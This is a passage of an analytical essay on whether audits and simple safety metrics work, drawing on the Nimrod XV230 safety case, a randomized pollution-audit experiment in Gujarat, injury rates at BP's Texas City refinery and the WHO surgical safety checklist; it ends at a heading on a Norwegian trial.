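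Comparing retailers of similar size may show whether PCI DSS assessments themselves prevent breaches, apart from differences in the kind of company that gets one. Visa requires an outside assessor starting at six million transactions a year. Retailers just above and just below that line are probably much alike, except that many of those below it assess themselves. If outside assessments prevent breaches, the retailers just above the line should have fewer of them, and the card brands and banks have the data to check this.

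## What audits check: the Nimrod aircraft and factory pollution in Gujarat

Much of what PCI DSS assessors and SOC 2 accountants examine is paperwork, such as policies, logs and lists of who may use which system. In the 1990s Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, argued that audits of any subject tend to become checks of paperwork, even when everyone involved is diligent and honest.

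### Checking the checks

Power's *The Audit Society* (1999) traces the growth of auditing to political demands for accountability and control. Suppose, for example, that a city has 2,000 restaurant kitchens and five food inspectors, who each work 200 days a year. If an inspector spends a day watching each kitchen, the city can check each one once every two years, and the cooks will be on their best behavior that day. So the city tells the kitchens to record their fridge temperatures, and the inspectors spend an hour a year reading each kitchen's log. The logs cover every kitchen on every day of the year, and reading them takes a quarter of the inspectors' time. But the inspectors now check whether each kitchen monitors itself, and they no longer look at any food. LSE's summary of Power's research describes this as a shift from direct to indirect government, in which regulators rely on organizations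 to control themselves.

The kitchens then adapt to the log. A cook takes the temperature at nine because the form has a box for nine, although the fridge is warmest at two, after being opened throughout lunch. A large restaurant hires someone to keep the records in order. Power called this making an organization auditable. Means-ends decoupling can begin this way, since every kitchen follows the rule about logs.

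Finally, the audit reassures the city council, which worries less about food poisoning after reading that 97% of kitchens keep complete logs. But nobody counted cases of food poisoning, so the report would be the same whether they had risen, fallen or stayed level.

Power thought audits had some use, but that people expected more from them than auditors could deliver, and that they often had harmful side effects on the organizations audited. He also noticed that scandals rarely reduce the demand for auditing. When a company collapses soon after a clean audit, people tend to blame that auditor and ask for stricter audits.

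The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern saw something similar in British universities, whose teaching, research and administration had come under national scrutiny. Strathern (1997), in *‘Improving ratings’*, the source of the popular wording of Goodhart's law, pointed out that audits of teaching covered students' education less than what the university provided for it. A department might have a feedback form for every course without anyone knowing whether the students had understood the lectures. She wrote that audit had "a life of its own that jeopardizes the life it audits". But Strathern was commenting on a system she worked in, and she did not measure whether students learned less because of it. Shore and Wright (2015), in *Audit Culture Revisited*, extended the complaint to rankings and ratings of all kinds.

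Power's theory had critics from early on, including Humphrey and Owen (2000), in *Debating the ‘Power’ of Audit*. It is hard to say what would count against the theory. If a hospital's staff ignore the auditors, Power can say that the audit is an empty ritual. If they reorganize their work around it, he can say that the audit has taken over the hospital. Both happen, but a theory that fits both outcomes doesn't predict much. Power (2024), in *Twenty-five years of the audit society*, responded to another complaint, that he had not explained how these effects persist and change. He proposed a model of the audit trail, in which people who must record everything they do gradually come to think in terms of records. This may explain why auditing lasts, but not whether audited kitchens cause less food poisoning. Finding that out would require counting cases of food poisoning independently of the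 auditor and comparing kitchens under different kinds of audit.

### The loss of Nimrod XV230

Investigators can sometimes compare the paperwork with what it describes, but only after an accident. On September 2, 2006, a Royal Air Force reconnaissance aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Helmand Province in Afghanistan after refueling in flight. The fire was in a part of the lower fuselage that the crew could not reach and had no fire suppression system. The aircraft exploded, and all 14 people on board died.

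The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave, who led an inquiry for the government, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that fuel had leaked onto a pipe at about 400 degrees, and that the aircraft's design had made this possible for decades. The investigators had little wreckage to examine. According to the Review's executive summary, reprinted in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, enemy forces cut short the work at the crash site, although the investigators recovered photographs and recording equipment. BAE Systems, the aircraft's manufacturer, replied that the cause "will never finally be determined", as quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash*. That may be true, but the Ministry of Defence had paid BAE to look for this kind of hazard.

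BAE's job was to write a safety case, which is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Britain began requiring safety cases for offshore oil platforms after a fire on one, Piper Alpha, killed 167 people in 1988. BAE had to work out what could go wrong with the Nimrod and show that each danger was under control. In principle, this should be much harder to do without thinking than working through a checklist that somebody else wrote, as a company can do to comply with PCI DSS.

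The Nimrod's safety case took almost four years, from April 2001 to March 2005, and cost more than £400,000, according to a passage of the Review quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of Deviance*. Haddon-Cave called it "a lamentable job from start to finish". He returned to the subject in a talk to nuclear engineers, *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (Haddon-Cave, 2017). None of the crews or engineers at RAF Kinloss, the Nimrods' base, had helped write the safety case, and very few knew it existed. Safety cases for old aircraft were often what he called archaeology, a search through decades-old design documents. These could show that the aircraft had met its requirements when new, but not its condition 30 years later. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes how the search became self-fulfilling, because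 the compilers looked for documents showing that the Nimrod was safe rather than for gaps in its safety.

### "Safe anyway"

Haddon-Cave thought the work was poor mainly because many people assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" after 30 years of successful flying. People who assume an aircraft is safe will naturally treat its safety case as paperwork.

Thirty years of flying is real evidence for the belief, but it is weaker evidence than it seems when the accident is rare. Suppose a fleet has flown 300,000 hours without a fatal fire. A common statistical rule of thumb is to divide three by the number of accident-free hours, which gives the highest accident rate still reasonably consistent with the record, in this case one fire per 100,000 hours. At that rate, the fleet would have a 63% chance of at least one fatal fire in its next 100,000 hours.

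The rule also depends on the future being like the past, but the Nimrods were getting older and flying more. Their record was not entirely clean either, since they had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without causing much alarm. Haddon-Cave described this as the "normalization of deviance", the sociologist Diane Vaughan's term for how people get used to a warning sign when nothing bad follows it.

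### The sign-off

In 2004, BAE presented its work to the ministry as finished, but it had left 40% of the hazards "Open" and 30% "Unclassified", according to the executive summary reprinted by Parallel Project Training. Nobody had yet shown that the open hazards were under control, and the unclassified ones had no risk rating. The two groups presumably overlap, because a hazard would normally be rated before it was closed. The hazard that destroyed XV230 was among those that nobody had dealt with properly.

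Haddon-Cave wrote that the ministry accepted the safety case "during a PowerPoint session on a warm afternoon". He found that BAE had given the ministry the misleading impression that the work was complete. The ministry had hired QinetiQ, a defense technology company, as an independent adviser, but QinetiQ's staff had not read BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave criticized both the ministry and QinetiQ for not asking intelligent questions, and Human Factors 101 repeats his verdict that the ministry had "outsourced its thinking". The ministry's own Nimrod team later went through the remaining hazards and rated the one involving the hot pipe as tolerable.

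Several people could have caught the problem by opening the list of hazards, but each seems to have been reassured by someone else's involvement. The ministry had a manufacturer and an independent adviser, the adviser had the manufacturer's assurance, and the manufacturer had a customer who seemed satisfied. For many of the hazards, nobody had done the work that these three parties appeared to be checking.

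Haddon-Cave found that audits of military safety cases generally looked at the process of writing them and not at their substance. Lord Cullen's earlier inquiry into the 1999 train collision at Ladbroke Grove in London, which killed 31 people, had heard the same about the railways. A former railway inspector told the inquiry that auditors "tended to chase paper trails". They checked whether a railway company was following its safety case, but seldom whether the safety case was any good. This is a very good example of Power's argument. A safety case is a company's account of how it controls its own risks, so an auditor who checks only whether the account is in order examines neither the controls nor the trains.

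### Budget cuts

Haddon-Cave also blamed financial pressure. *Cuts, Change, Dilution and Distraction*, a chapter of the Review, begins with the findings of a team that examined the Nimrod fleet in 1998 and reported low staffing, declining experience and too much work. The team warned that safety would need close attention if resources kept shrinking. Its concerns were dismissed in the notes of a meeting that September as "uninformed, crew-room level, emotive comment".

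The ministry's budget then fell by 3% between 2000 and 2003, on top of assumed efficiency savings of 3% a year. The Defence Logistics Organisation, which kept the aircraft flying, had to cut its costs by 20% in about five years. During the cuts, the ministry abolished the post of chief engineer of the RAF and stopped carrying out full airworthiness audits. Meanwhile, the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan increased the Nimrods' workload, and delays to their replacement kept them in service longer. A former senior officer told the inquiry that ambitious officers had once needed to master airworthiness, but that by 2004 they needed to master their budgets.

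This is close to the cost-pressure explanation for why organizations stop at a minimum. The ministry's rules required a safety case, so the ministry paid for one. The rules could not ensure that the officers in charge read it skeptically, and Haddon-Cave concluded that they gave it far too little attention because they were busy cutting costs. He thought this pressure partly explained their failures but did not excuse them.

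It is harder to say how much the cuts mattered compared with other causes, because Haddon-Cave had no similar fleet that had escaped them. He found the same faults in "a significant proportion" of the ministry's safety cases, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*, but those projects were mostly under the same financial pressure. The railway evidence suggests that the ministry's cuts can't be the only cause. Railway companies, which weren't subject to the ministry's savings targets, had also produced long, bureaucratic safety cases, often written by consultants. So it seems likely that safety cases drift towards paperwork even without unusual pressure, and that cuts make this worse.

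### Was the safety case a permission slip?

The Nimrod only partly supports Haddon-Cave's claim, in his 2017 talk, that military safety cases had become "positively dangerous" because they lulled people into a false sense of security. The crews and engineers at Kinloss had never heard of the Nimrod's safety case, so it can't have lulled them. The aircraft had also flown for about three decades before the safety case existed, and it would almost certainly have kept flying without one, since nobody grounded the fleet while BAE was preparing it.

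The safety case could have reassured the managers who signed it, and finishing it gave them a reason to turn to other things. But the lost opportunity probably did more harm. The ministry had, unusually, paid people to spend years thinking about what might destroy a Nimrod, and once the work was officially done it was unlikely to pay for it again soon. The false belief that the Nimrod was safe came before the safety case and helped to ruin it, because people who were already sure of the conclusion wrote the case to fit. So this isn't really an example of people being misled by a pass.

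### What Haddon-Cave wanted instead

In the same talk, Haddon-Cave still called safety cases "invaluable". The Review recommended that the ministry keep them, as long as it wrote them itself and made them much shorter. It also recommended that pilots, crews and maintenance engineers have a major part in the writing, and that each type of aircraft have one concise document for its whole life, backed by a single register of risks.

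He also wanted to rename safety cases "risk cases". The ministry's standard had defined a safety case as a compelling and comprehensive argument that a system "is safe". The new definition required only "reasonable confirmation" that risks were as low as reasonably practicable, the usual test in British safety law. Under this definition, which sounds less demanding, the author has to start by listing the risks instead of collecting documents to show that the aircraft is safe.

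In December 2009, the defence secretary, Bob Ainsworth, told MPs that the government would create a military aviation authority and change how it managed airworthiness and worked with industry (UK Parliament, *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement*, 2009). DE&S, the ministry's procurement arm, counts the new regulator among the most significant results of the Review. Ministry of Defence guidance still uses the term "safety case" rather than the Review's new name, although it now has a section on what to do if a safety case shows that the system is not safe enough. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the ministry's safety cases before and after the Review, so it is hard to know whether the newer ones identify more hazards.

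### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Four economists made the comparison needed to test Power's theory in an experiment at hundreds of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. They ran it with the state's pollution regulator in 2009 and 2010, and described it in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat had required factories with a high potential to pollute to submit an environmental audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent their report to the factory and the regulator. The written safeguards were strict. Auditors needed relevant degrees and a new certificate every two years. No firm could audit the same factory for more than three years in a row,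 and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the certificate.

Factories reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit. But an honest audit cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, and most of the factories made textiles, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports useless and barely read them. Factory owners had gone to court to end the audits, arguing that the regulator did nothing with them.

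The experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. The economists randomly chose about half of them for a new system, in which factories no longer picked or paid their auditors. Instead, the economists assigned auditors at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges then visited unannounced and repeated a random 20% of the measurements, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on how well their readings matched these back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

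Near the end of the second year, the economists also ordered back-checks at some of the factories that had kept the old system. For particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust, the limit was 150 milligrams per cubic meter of chimney gas. Auditors under the old system reported 73% of factories at between 75% and 100% of that limit and 7% above it. The back-checks found 19% in that range and 59% above the limit.

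The back-checks did not bunch just under the limit as the auditors' readings did. They would have if the bunching had an honest cause, such as factories cleaning up only as much as they had to, or the regulator setting the limit to suit them. The back-checks also found more very clean factories than the auditors did, which is hard to explain if the auditors were only doing favors for dirty ones. Duflo and colleagues suggest that auditors made up readings just below the limit, even when the true readings would have looked better, because this was cheaper than measuring.

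Across all the pollutants, the new system removed most of the false reports. The first three rows below come from the study's estimates, and the last is calculated from them.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Readings within the limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Gap between the two, in percentage points | 28.8 | 5.4 |
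| Chance that a reading reported as within the limit really was, at most | 66% | 92% |

The last row assumes that auditors never reported a clean reading as a dirty one. If they sometimes did, the chances are lower. Under the old system, 56% of readings were actually within the limit, and a passing report raised the chance of that to 66% at best. The new system made a passing report useful evidence, but it did not end false reporting. Auditors still reported 39% of factories as just under the limit for particulate matter, compared with 14% in the back-checks.

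### What the factories did

The factories under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the economists measured emissions at factories in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new-system group. Water pollution was 0.30 lower, while the difference in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero. Part of the overall difference came from a few very dirty factories under the old system, and capping the most extreme readings reduced it to between 0.11 and 0.14.

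The share of readings within the limit rose by a statistically insignificant 2.7 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from the dirtiest factories, which apparently cut their pollution a lot but stayed above the limit. The regulator's records show that it threatened to close a factory or cut off its power less than 10% of the time when a reading was less than one and a half times the limit, but more than 70% of the time when a reading was above ten times the limit. Factories seem to have responded to the level at which they might actually lose their electricity, which was far above the limit.

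This result suggests that honest audits alone don't make a minimum standard work as written. The regulator learned from the audits which factories were over the limit, but the limit that applied in practice still depended on how the regulator responded.

### How far incentives explain the failure

Some audit firms, including 15 of 34 in the second year, worked under both systems at once. They were about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit under the new system than under the old one. They had the same staff and training in both cases, so the errors in the old reports came largely from the auditors' incentives, not mainly from an inability to measure pollution. The regulator could fix much of this problem within two years.

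The fix was also fairly cheap. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the costs at about $1,300 per factory and the benefits of cleaner air and water at $7,300. Their estimate of the factories' clean-up costs covered equipment but not its running costs.

The economists introduced the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution under the new system jumped at the start of the second year, when accuracy began to affect auditors' pay, which suggests that the bonuses helped. Paying auditors more would probably have achieved little without the back-checks, since auditors could have taken the extra money and kept making up the numbers. The experiment also lasted only two years, and over a longer period auditors might learn to collude with the people who check them.

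This evidence gives Power's theory mixed support. As he would have predicted, the old audits gave a reassuring picture that had little to do with the pollution. But the auditors in Gujarat were supposed to measure pollution directly, not to check whether the factories had a good system for measuring it. So an audit can fail even when the auditor's job is to measure the problem directly, and some audits that look like empty rituals may only need someone else to pay the auditor. In every audit market Duflo and colleagues knew of, the audited party hired its own auditor. The question of who should hire the auditor now arises for audits of AI developers too.

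Haddon-Cave wanted the ministry to stop handing its safety cases to outsiders, while the economists took control of the audits away from the factories. The two approaches are compatible because writing a safety case and checking one are different jobs. The people who fly and repair an aircraft know most about what can go wrong with it, so they should help write the safety case, but it doesn't follow that they should approve it. QinetiQ was a separate company from BAE, but its independence achieved nothing because its staff did not look at the work.

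A back-check on the Nimrod's safety case could have stopped the sign-off in an afternoon. If 40% of the hazards were open, a reviewer who picked five at random and asked to see the evidence would have had about a 92% chance of finding at least one open (1 − 0.6^5). But this would have shown only that the work was unfinished. A second team can check a pollution reading by measuring again, but no instrument can measure whether somebody has judged a fire risk correctly. To see that the hot pipe was not a tolerable risk, the reviewer would have needed to know the aircraft or ask somebody at Kinloss who did.

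## Accident ratios as a sign of safety in oil refining

The Nimrod's safety case took almost four years to write, but most managers want something they can check every month. So they often use a heuristic, a rule of thumb that deliberately ignores some of the available information. For decades, for example, oil companies judged a refinery's safety largely by how many of its workers got hurt. Managers at BP's Texas City refinery praised its safety record six days before an explosion there killed 15 people.

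### Why managers adopt simple rules

In the 1990s the organizational theorist Eric Abrahamson argued that management techniques spread partly as fashions. Consultants, business schools and magazines compete to supply new ones, and managers adopt them to look rational and up to date. If all of a company's competitors run quality circles, its managers will find it awkward to explain why they don't. A technique that spread this way may still work, but its popularity is weak evidence that it does.

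The fashions Abrahamson describes are short-lived, though. Articles about quality circles multiplied around 1980 and then became rare within a few years. American companies have used the injury rate for about half a century, partly because the law already requires them to record injuries. Fashion therefore probably explains safety slogans better than it explains the use of the injury rate.

The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has spent much of his career defending simple rules. One of his favorite examples is dividing savings equally among the available investments. In 2009, the finance researchers DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal division with 14 more sophisticated methods, and none consistently beat it. They estimated that with 25 investments, the standard optimizing method would need about 3,000 months of data to do better. A complex method must estimate many quantities from the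 same limited data, so its results partly reflect chance.

In 2011, Bingham and Eisenhardt made a similar case about companies, after studying six young technology firms that were expanding abroad. The managers learned a few rules from experience, such as which countries to enter first, and later dropped or replaced some of them. The study suggests that people arrive at good rules by learning them from experience and then revising them, but six firms are too few to show that such rules beat careful analysis.

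A simple rule tends to do well when data is scarce, the future is hard to predict, and the one factor it uses tracks the outcome. People also need to find out fairly soon when the rule fails. A firm entering its fifth country will know within a year or two whether it chose badly. A refinery can go 30 years without a major explosion, so a manager who judges explosion risk by the injury rate may retire before learning that the rule was wrong.

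### Heinrich's ratio

The belief that small injuries reveal the risk of large accidents owes a lot to Herbert William Heinrich, who worked in the engineering and inspection division of the Travelers Insurance Company. Safety+Health's *Examining the foundation* describes the accident triangle from his 1931 book. Heinrich wrote that out of 330 accidents, 300 cause no injury, 29 cause minor injuries and one causes a major injury. He wanted factory owners to treat the 300 harmless accidents as warnings.

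Heinrich drew on insurance claims and factory records, but his original files are lost, so nobody can check the numbers. Harmless accidents don't lead to claims, so his figure of 300 must have been largely an estimate. He counted any injury reported to an insurer as "major", and most of those were far from fatal. In later editions he also specified that the 330 accidents were of the same kind and involved the same person. For example, a worker might slip on the same oily step 330 times, catching himself 300 times, bruising himself 29 times and breaking his wrist once. Cleaning the step would prevent both the bruises and the broken wrist.

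The accident ratio was meant for accidents of the same kind, but people dropped that condition and applied it to disasters. They added up every injury on a site, whether from an oily step or a leaking pipe, and took a falling total to mean that serious accidents were becoming less likely. That follows only if minor and serious accidents have the same causes.

Suppose 40 workers at a refinery are injured in a year, 38 in falls and other everyday accidents and two by leaks. The managers install handrails and buy better boots, which cuts everyday injuries to 19. They also put off repairing pipes, and leaks injure three people. Total injuries fall 45%, from 40 to 22, even though injuries from leaks rise by half.

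Frank Bird's analysis of 1,753,498 accidents in the 1960s also gave a different ratio, with about ten minor injuries for each serious one instead of 29. *Quality indicators for ICU*, a set of guidelines for intensive care units in India, notes that people call Heinrich's ratio a "law" although it was only an estimate, and that Bird tested it more than 30 years later.

Some researchers still treat the ratio as a law. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* reported one explosion in about 24,000 Chinese foundries between 2001 and 2012. The paper used Heinrich's triangle to infer another 329 accidents behind it and gave the frequency of explosions as 0.00125 a year. That figure is all 330 accidents divided by 264,000 (24,000 foundries times 11 years). Dividing only the one real explosion by 264,000 gives a frequency 330 times lower.

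The safety specialist Fred Manuele was devoted to Heinrich's principles into the 1960s and later became one of their main critics. In *Reviewing Heinrich* (2011), he argued that people accept such principles without adequate evidence, and that the principles are very hard to dislodge once a whole profession believes them.

### The explosion at Texas City

On March 23, 2005, workers at Texas City were restarting a unit that made ingredients for gasoline, and they overfilled a tall distillation tower. The US Chemical Safety and Hazard Investigation Board (CSB), a federal agency, investigated the accident and published its findings in *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007). Shortly before the explosion, the control room's display showed about 8 feet of liquid in the tower, which actually held 158 feet. The liquid overflowed and shot out of a vent stack that had no flare to burn it off safely.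 An idling pickup truck probably ignited the vapor. The explosion killed 15 people, all in or near office trailers parked close to the stack, and injured another 180.

Engineers distinguish personal safety, which covers falls, cuts and vehicle accidents, from process safety, which means keeping flammable and toxic materials inside the equipment. BP's reporting rules for its refineries covered injuries and days off work in detail but required no explicit measures of process safety. At BP's Texas City refinery, half of the bonus plan depended on costs and 10% on safety. In 2003 and 2004, the plan's only safety measure was the rate of recordable injuries, which left out deaths. Three workers died at the refinery in 2004, but BP still raised the site's bonuses.

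The refinery did have a small process safety team, whose measures included the share of promised safety repairs and other actions that staff completed. BP removed this measure from the bonus formula in 2003, and the share fell from 95% in 2002 to 79% in 2004. Leaks and other releases of material rose from 399 in 2002 to 607 in 2004. In July 2004, the site's managers told a visiting executive that their recordable injury rate was the "best ever".

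Texas City's managers also seem to have shared Heinrich's view that workers cause most accidents. Heinrich had blamed 88% of accidents on unsafe acts by workers, and a 2001 presentation at the refinery gave a figure of 90%. In 2004 a program at the site collected 48,000 observations of people at work, but it rarely looked at equipment or management decisions. The injury figures may also have become less reliable, as Goodhart's law would suggest. The refinery's 2005 safety plan warned that staff were not reporting every incident because they feared the consequences.

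### Budget cuts and warnings

Maintenance spending at Texas City fell by 41% between 1992 and 1999, mostly under its previous owner, Amoco. After merging with Amoco, BP asked its businesses to cut their cash costs by another 25%. The head of one BP refinery thought this was unsafe and refused to make the full cut. Texas City came close to the target by cutting inspectors, training, fire drills and maintenance, among other things. In late 2004, BP's refining executives asked for another 25% cut for 2005, and the site's manager got less than half of it reversed. The refinery made over $1 billion in profit in 2004, more than any other BP refinery.

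BP had several warnings before the explosion. A 2002 study found the refinery in poor repair and raised serious concerns about a major accident. In November 2004, managers showed supervisors a slide that read "Texas City is not a safe place to work" and photographs of the 23 people killed there since 1974. Consultants from the Telos Group then surveyed 1,080 employees and reported in January 2005 that they had never seen such intense worry about a catastrophe. Workers told them that managers were "too worried about seat belts". A business plan dated March 15, eight days before the explosion, warned that the refinery would probably kill someone within 12 to 18 months.

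The executives in charge of refining had heard much of this at a meeting in February. Their vice president for health and safety told the CSB that they considered intervening further at Texas City but didn't because the injury rates had improved. This is much better evidence that people treated a good number as permission not to act than anything from Target or the Nimrod, because the executives knew about the problems and had the power to act, and one of their own colleagues gave the number as their reason for holding back. He may have made the decision sound neater than it was, but this would be an odd excuse to invent, since it makes BP look foolish.

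It is harder to say how many people at BP believed that the injury rate measured the risk of an explosion. A panel led by former secretary of state James Baker, which BP asked to review all five of its US refineries, concluded that the company had mistaken improving injury rates for acceptable process safety, and that this gave it false confidence (BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel, 2007). But three of BP's process safety engineers, including the process safety manager at Texas City, had already published an article explaining that days off work were a poor guide to process safety. They wrote it after three accidents at BP's Grangemouth complex in Scotland in 2000.

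The Telos consultants gave a less innocent explanation, which was that an injury counted against the manager in charge at the time, while the consequences of skipped maintenance might come later, under a different manager. Texas City had nine plant managers in about ten years, so a manager could realistically expect to have left by then. The Baker panel said it did not have enough information to tell whether BP had ever deliberately withheld money for safety. My guess is that both explanations are partly right, and that executives in London were more likely to have misread the number, while managers in Texas were more likely to have known better but lacked the money.

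The regulator relied on injury rates too. Convenience Store News' *BP, OSHA Get 'F' in Government's Final Report* quotes the CSB's criticism that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) concentrated on sites with high injury rates and paid less attention to rare catastrophes. OSHA had completed only one planned process safety inspection at Texas City, in 1998. After the explosion, it found 301 willful violations there. ICIS's *BP Texas City explosion may lead to major changes in process safety* (2007) reports that Carolyn Merritt, who had chaired the CSB, feared the same mistake was widespread among American companies.

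Five years later, BP was drilling a well in the Gulf of Mexico from the Deepwater Horizon, a rig owned by the contractor Transocean. On April 20, 2010, managers from both companies visited the rig, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that kept anyone off work for a day. The well blew out that evening and killed 11 people. During the visit, the crew had been struggling to interpret a pressure test, from which they should have concluded that the well was not sealed. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins later pointed out that the visitors had asked about topics such as slipping hazards and safety harnesses but had not looked closely at the test. Transocean later described 2010 as its best year ever for safety, based largely on its injury statistics, and paid its executives safety bonuses. The crew's injury record revealed little about the condition of the well, though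 it didn't cause the blowout, and the visitors might have missed the problem even without it.

### How much of an injury rate is luck

The rate is less informative than it looks, even as a measure of ordinary injuries. American companies usually report a total recordable incident rate (TRIR), the number of recordable injuries and illnesses per 200,000 hours of work, which is about how much 100 full-time employees work in a year. An injury is generally recordable if it needs treatment beyond first aid or keeps someone from their normal job.

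Suppose a refinery's 2,000 workers have 20 recordable injuries in an average year. Even if the refinery becomes no safer, there is about a 12% chance that next year's count will be at least eight lower than this year's. The managers could then announce a large improvement and collect a bonus for a drop that was due to chance.

*The Statistical Invalidity of TRIR as a Measure of Safety Performance* (Hallowell, Quashne and colleagues, 2020) compares imaginary companies. One has seven injuries in 980,000 hours, a rate of 1.4, and another has 24 in six million hours, a rate of 0.8. The plausible ranges for their underlying rates overlap, running from 0.69 to 2.95 for the first company and from 0.54 to 1.19 for the second, so the second may not be safer despite its lower rate. If the two were equally safe, the first would have seven or more of the 31 injuries about 13% of the time. To report a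 rate of 1.0 accurately to one decimal place, a company would need about 300 million hours of work.

They then tested the rate on 15 years of monthly records from ten construction companies. They called it "96-98% random" because their best model predicted the observed rate in only 2% to 4% of trials. This doesn't mean that managers control only 2% to 4% of injuries. Past rates predicted future ones reasonably well only with at least 100 months of data, which is longer than most managers stay in one job.

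Hallowell and colleagues found no association between a company's injury rate and deaths, which is the result most relevant to Texas City. I would put less weight on this than they do. They report 3.26 trillion hours of work, which would require about 109 million full-time workers for 15 years. They presumably meant billion, which would require a more believable 109,000 workers. At the construction industry's usual rate of roughly ten deaths per 100,000 workers a year, these companies would have had about 160 deaths, spread over 1,800 monthly records. With so few deaths, the study could easily have missed a moderate link between injuries and deaths. Still, a company that uses its injury rate to judge the risk of deaths needs evidence of a link, and this study found none.

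### When small accidents do predict large ones

Some evidence supports Heinrich. *Examining Factors That Influence the Existence of Heinrich’s Safety Triangle* (2018) used records from more than 25,000 workplaces and found that those with more low-severity incidents were more likely to have a death later, though whether the numbers formed a triangle depended on how the researchers defined severity. The finding is compatible with the construction results, because a comparison of thousands of workplaces can detect lasting differences between dangerous sites and safe ones, while monthly changes at ten companies are mostly luck. Neither study tested whether minor injuries predict explosions.

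The defenders' better argument is that small incidents predict large ones when they share a cause. Two aircraft passing too close to each other is nearly the same event as a collision, and *Detection of Common Causes between Air Traffic Serious and Major Incidents* looks for shared causes of this kind. According to *A chemical accident cause text mining method based on improved accident triangle*, British railways and Australian mines also study near misses to find errors that could later kill someone.

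Texas City is a good example for the defenders. In the five years before the explosion, the liquid in the same tower had risen above the range of its gauge in more than three-quarters of startups, and in nearly half of them it stayed there for over an hour. The vent system that released the fatal vapor had also been involved in eight earlier incidents, and BP had investigated only two of them as safety incidents. These were accidents of the same kind, as Heinrich had required, and nearly all of them were harmless. A rule to count how often the tower overfilled would have been as simple as one to watch the injury rate, and it would have given BP years of warning.

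The oil industry has since moved in this direction. In 2010 the American Petroleum Institute published a standard for measuring process safety, which includes counting leaks. Progress elsewhere has been slower. *Going Beyond TRIR to Measure and Improve Safety and Health Performance* (2026), a podcast from the American Society of Safety Professionals, was still explaining why the injury rate is an incomplete measure of safety. Its guest, Elif Erkal, recommended checking whether workers are properly protected from the hazards with enough energy to kill them.

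Better measures can also be unreliable. BP counted overdue inspections at its refineries, and these are much more closely related to the risk of an explosion than sprained ankles are. Its Cherry Point refinery in Washington State reported five in 2005 and none in any other year from 2000 to mid-2006. But BP's own auditors had found 207 overdue valves, tanks and vessels there in 2002. The refinery may have caught up before the end of that year, but when the Baker panel's consultants visited, they found several vessels and numerous pipes overdue again.

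## The surgical safety checklist

In 2008 the World Health Organization (WHO) published a one-page, 19-item checklist for use in any operating room. Researchers have since compared deaths and complications with and without it in hundreds of hospitals. Surgery is a fairer test of short standards than oil refining, because a surgical team can check a good deal about its patient in two minutes and usually learns within weeks whether the operation went badly. A refinery can go decades between explosions.

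Teams go through the list aloud during three pauses. At the sign-in, before anesthesia, a nurse and an anesthesia professional confirm the patient's identity, check for allergies, and make sure that a pulse oximeter, which measures blood oxygen, is working. At the time-out, just before the first cut, everyone in the room gives their name and role. They confirm the patient, the site and the procedure, and check that any antibiotics were given within the past hour. The surgeon then describes the critical steps and how much blood the patient may lose. At the sign-out, before the patient leaves the room, a nurse confirms that the sponge and needle counts are complete, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

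WHO (2009) stated at the foot of the checklist that it is "not intended to be comprehensive" and encouraged hospitals to add to it and change it. WHO's *Safe surgery* also describes the checklist as "not a regulatory device or a component of official policy". So WHO wrote it as a minimum standard for surgeons to adopt voluntarily, though some governments soon made it compulsory.

### Eight hospitals

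The first test of the checklist took place in 2007 and 2008 at eight hospitals, from Seattle and London to Ifakara in rural Tanzania. *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009) compared 3,733 patients who had operations before the checklist was introduced with 3,955 who had them afterwards. The rate of major complications fell from 11.0% to 7.0%, and the death rate fell by almost half.

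Besides the checklist, each hospital had a local project leader and the support of its managers, and each learned where it was falling short before introducing the checklist. Staff attended lectures or received direct guidance, and the study's leaders visited every site. Three hospitals also began giving antibiotics in the operating room instead of on the wards, where delays were common.

At one hospital, the checklist could plausibly have reduced infections by improving the use of antibiotics. The share of patients who got them properly rose from 30% to 96%, and infections of the surgical wound fell from 20.5% to 3.6%. The improvement at another hospital is harder to explain. Haynes and colleagues tracked six safety steps, such as counting sponges and checking the patient's airway. Staff at this hospital did all six for 94% of patients both before and after the checklist was introduced,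 but complications still fell from 11.6% to 7.0%. The checklist's introductions and briefings may have helped, since the study could not measure how often teams did those. Or the hospital may have been improving for some other reason, which a before-and-after study can't rule out.

The study lasted less than a year, so long-term trends in surgery can't explain much of the improvement. Haynes and colleagues also considered whether staff had behaved better because someone was watching. The improvement appeared whether or not a data collector was in the room, but everybody still knew a study was going on.

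### A randomized trial in Norway

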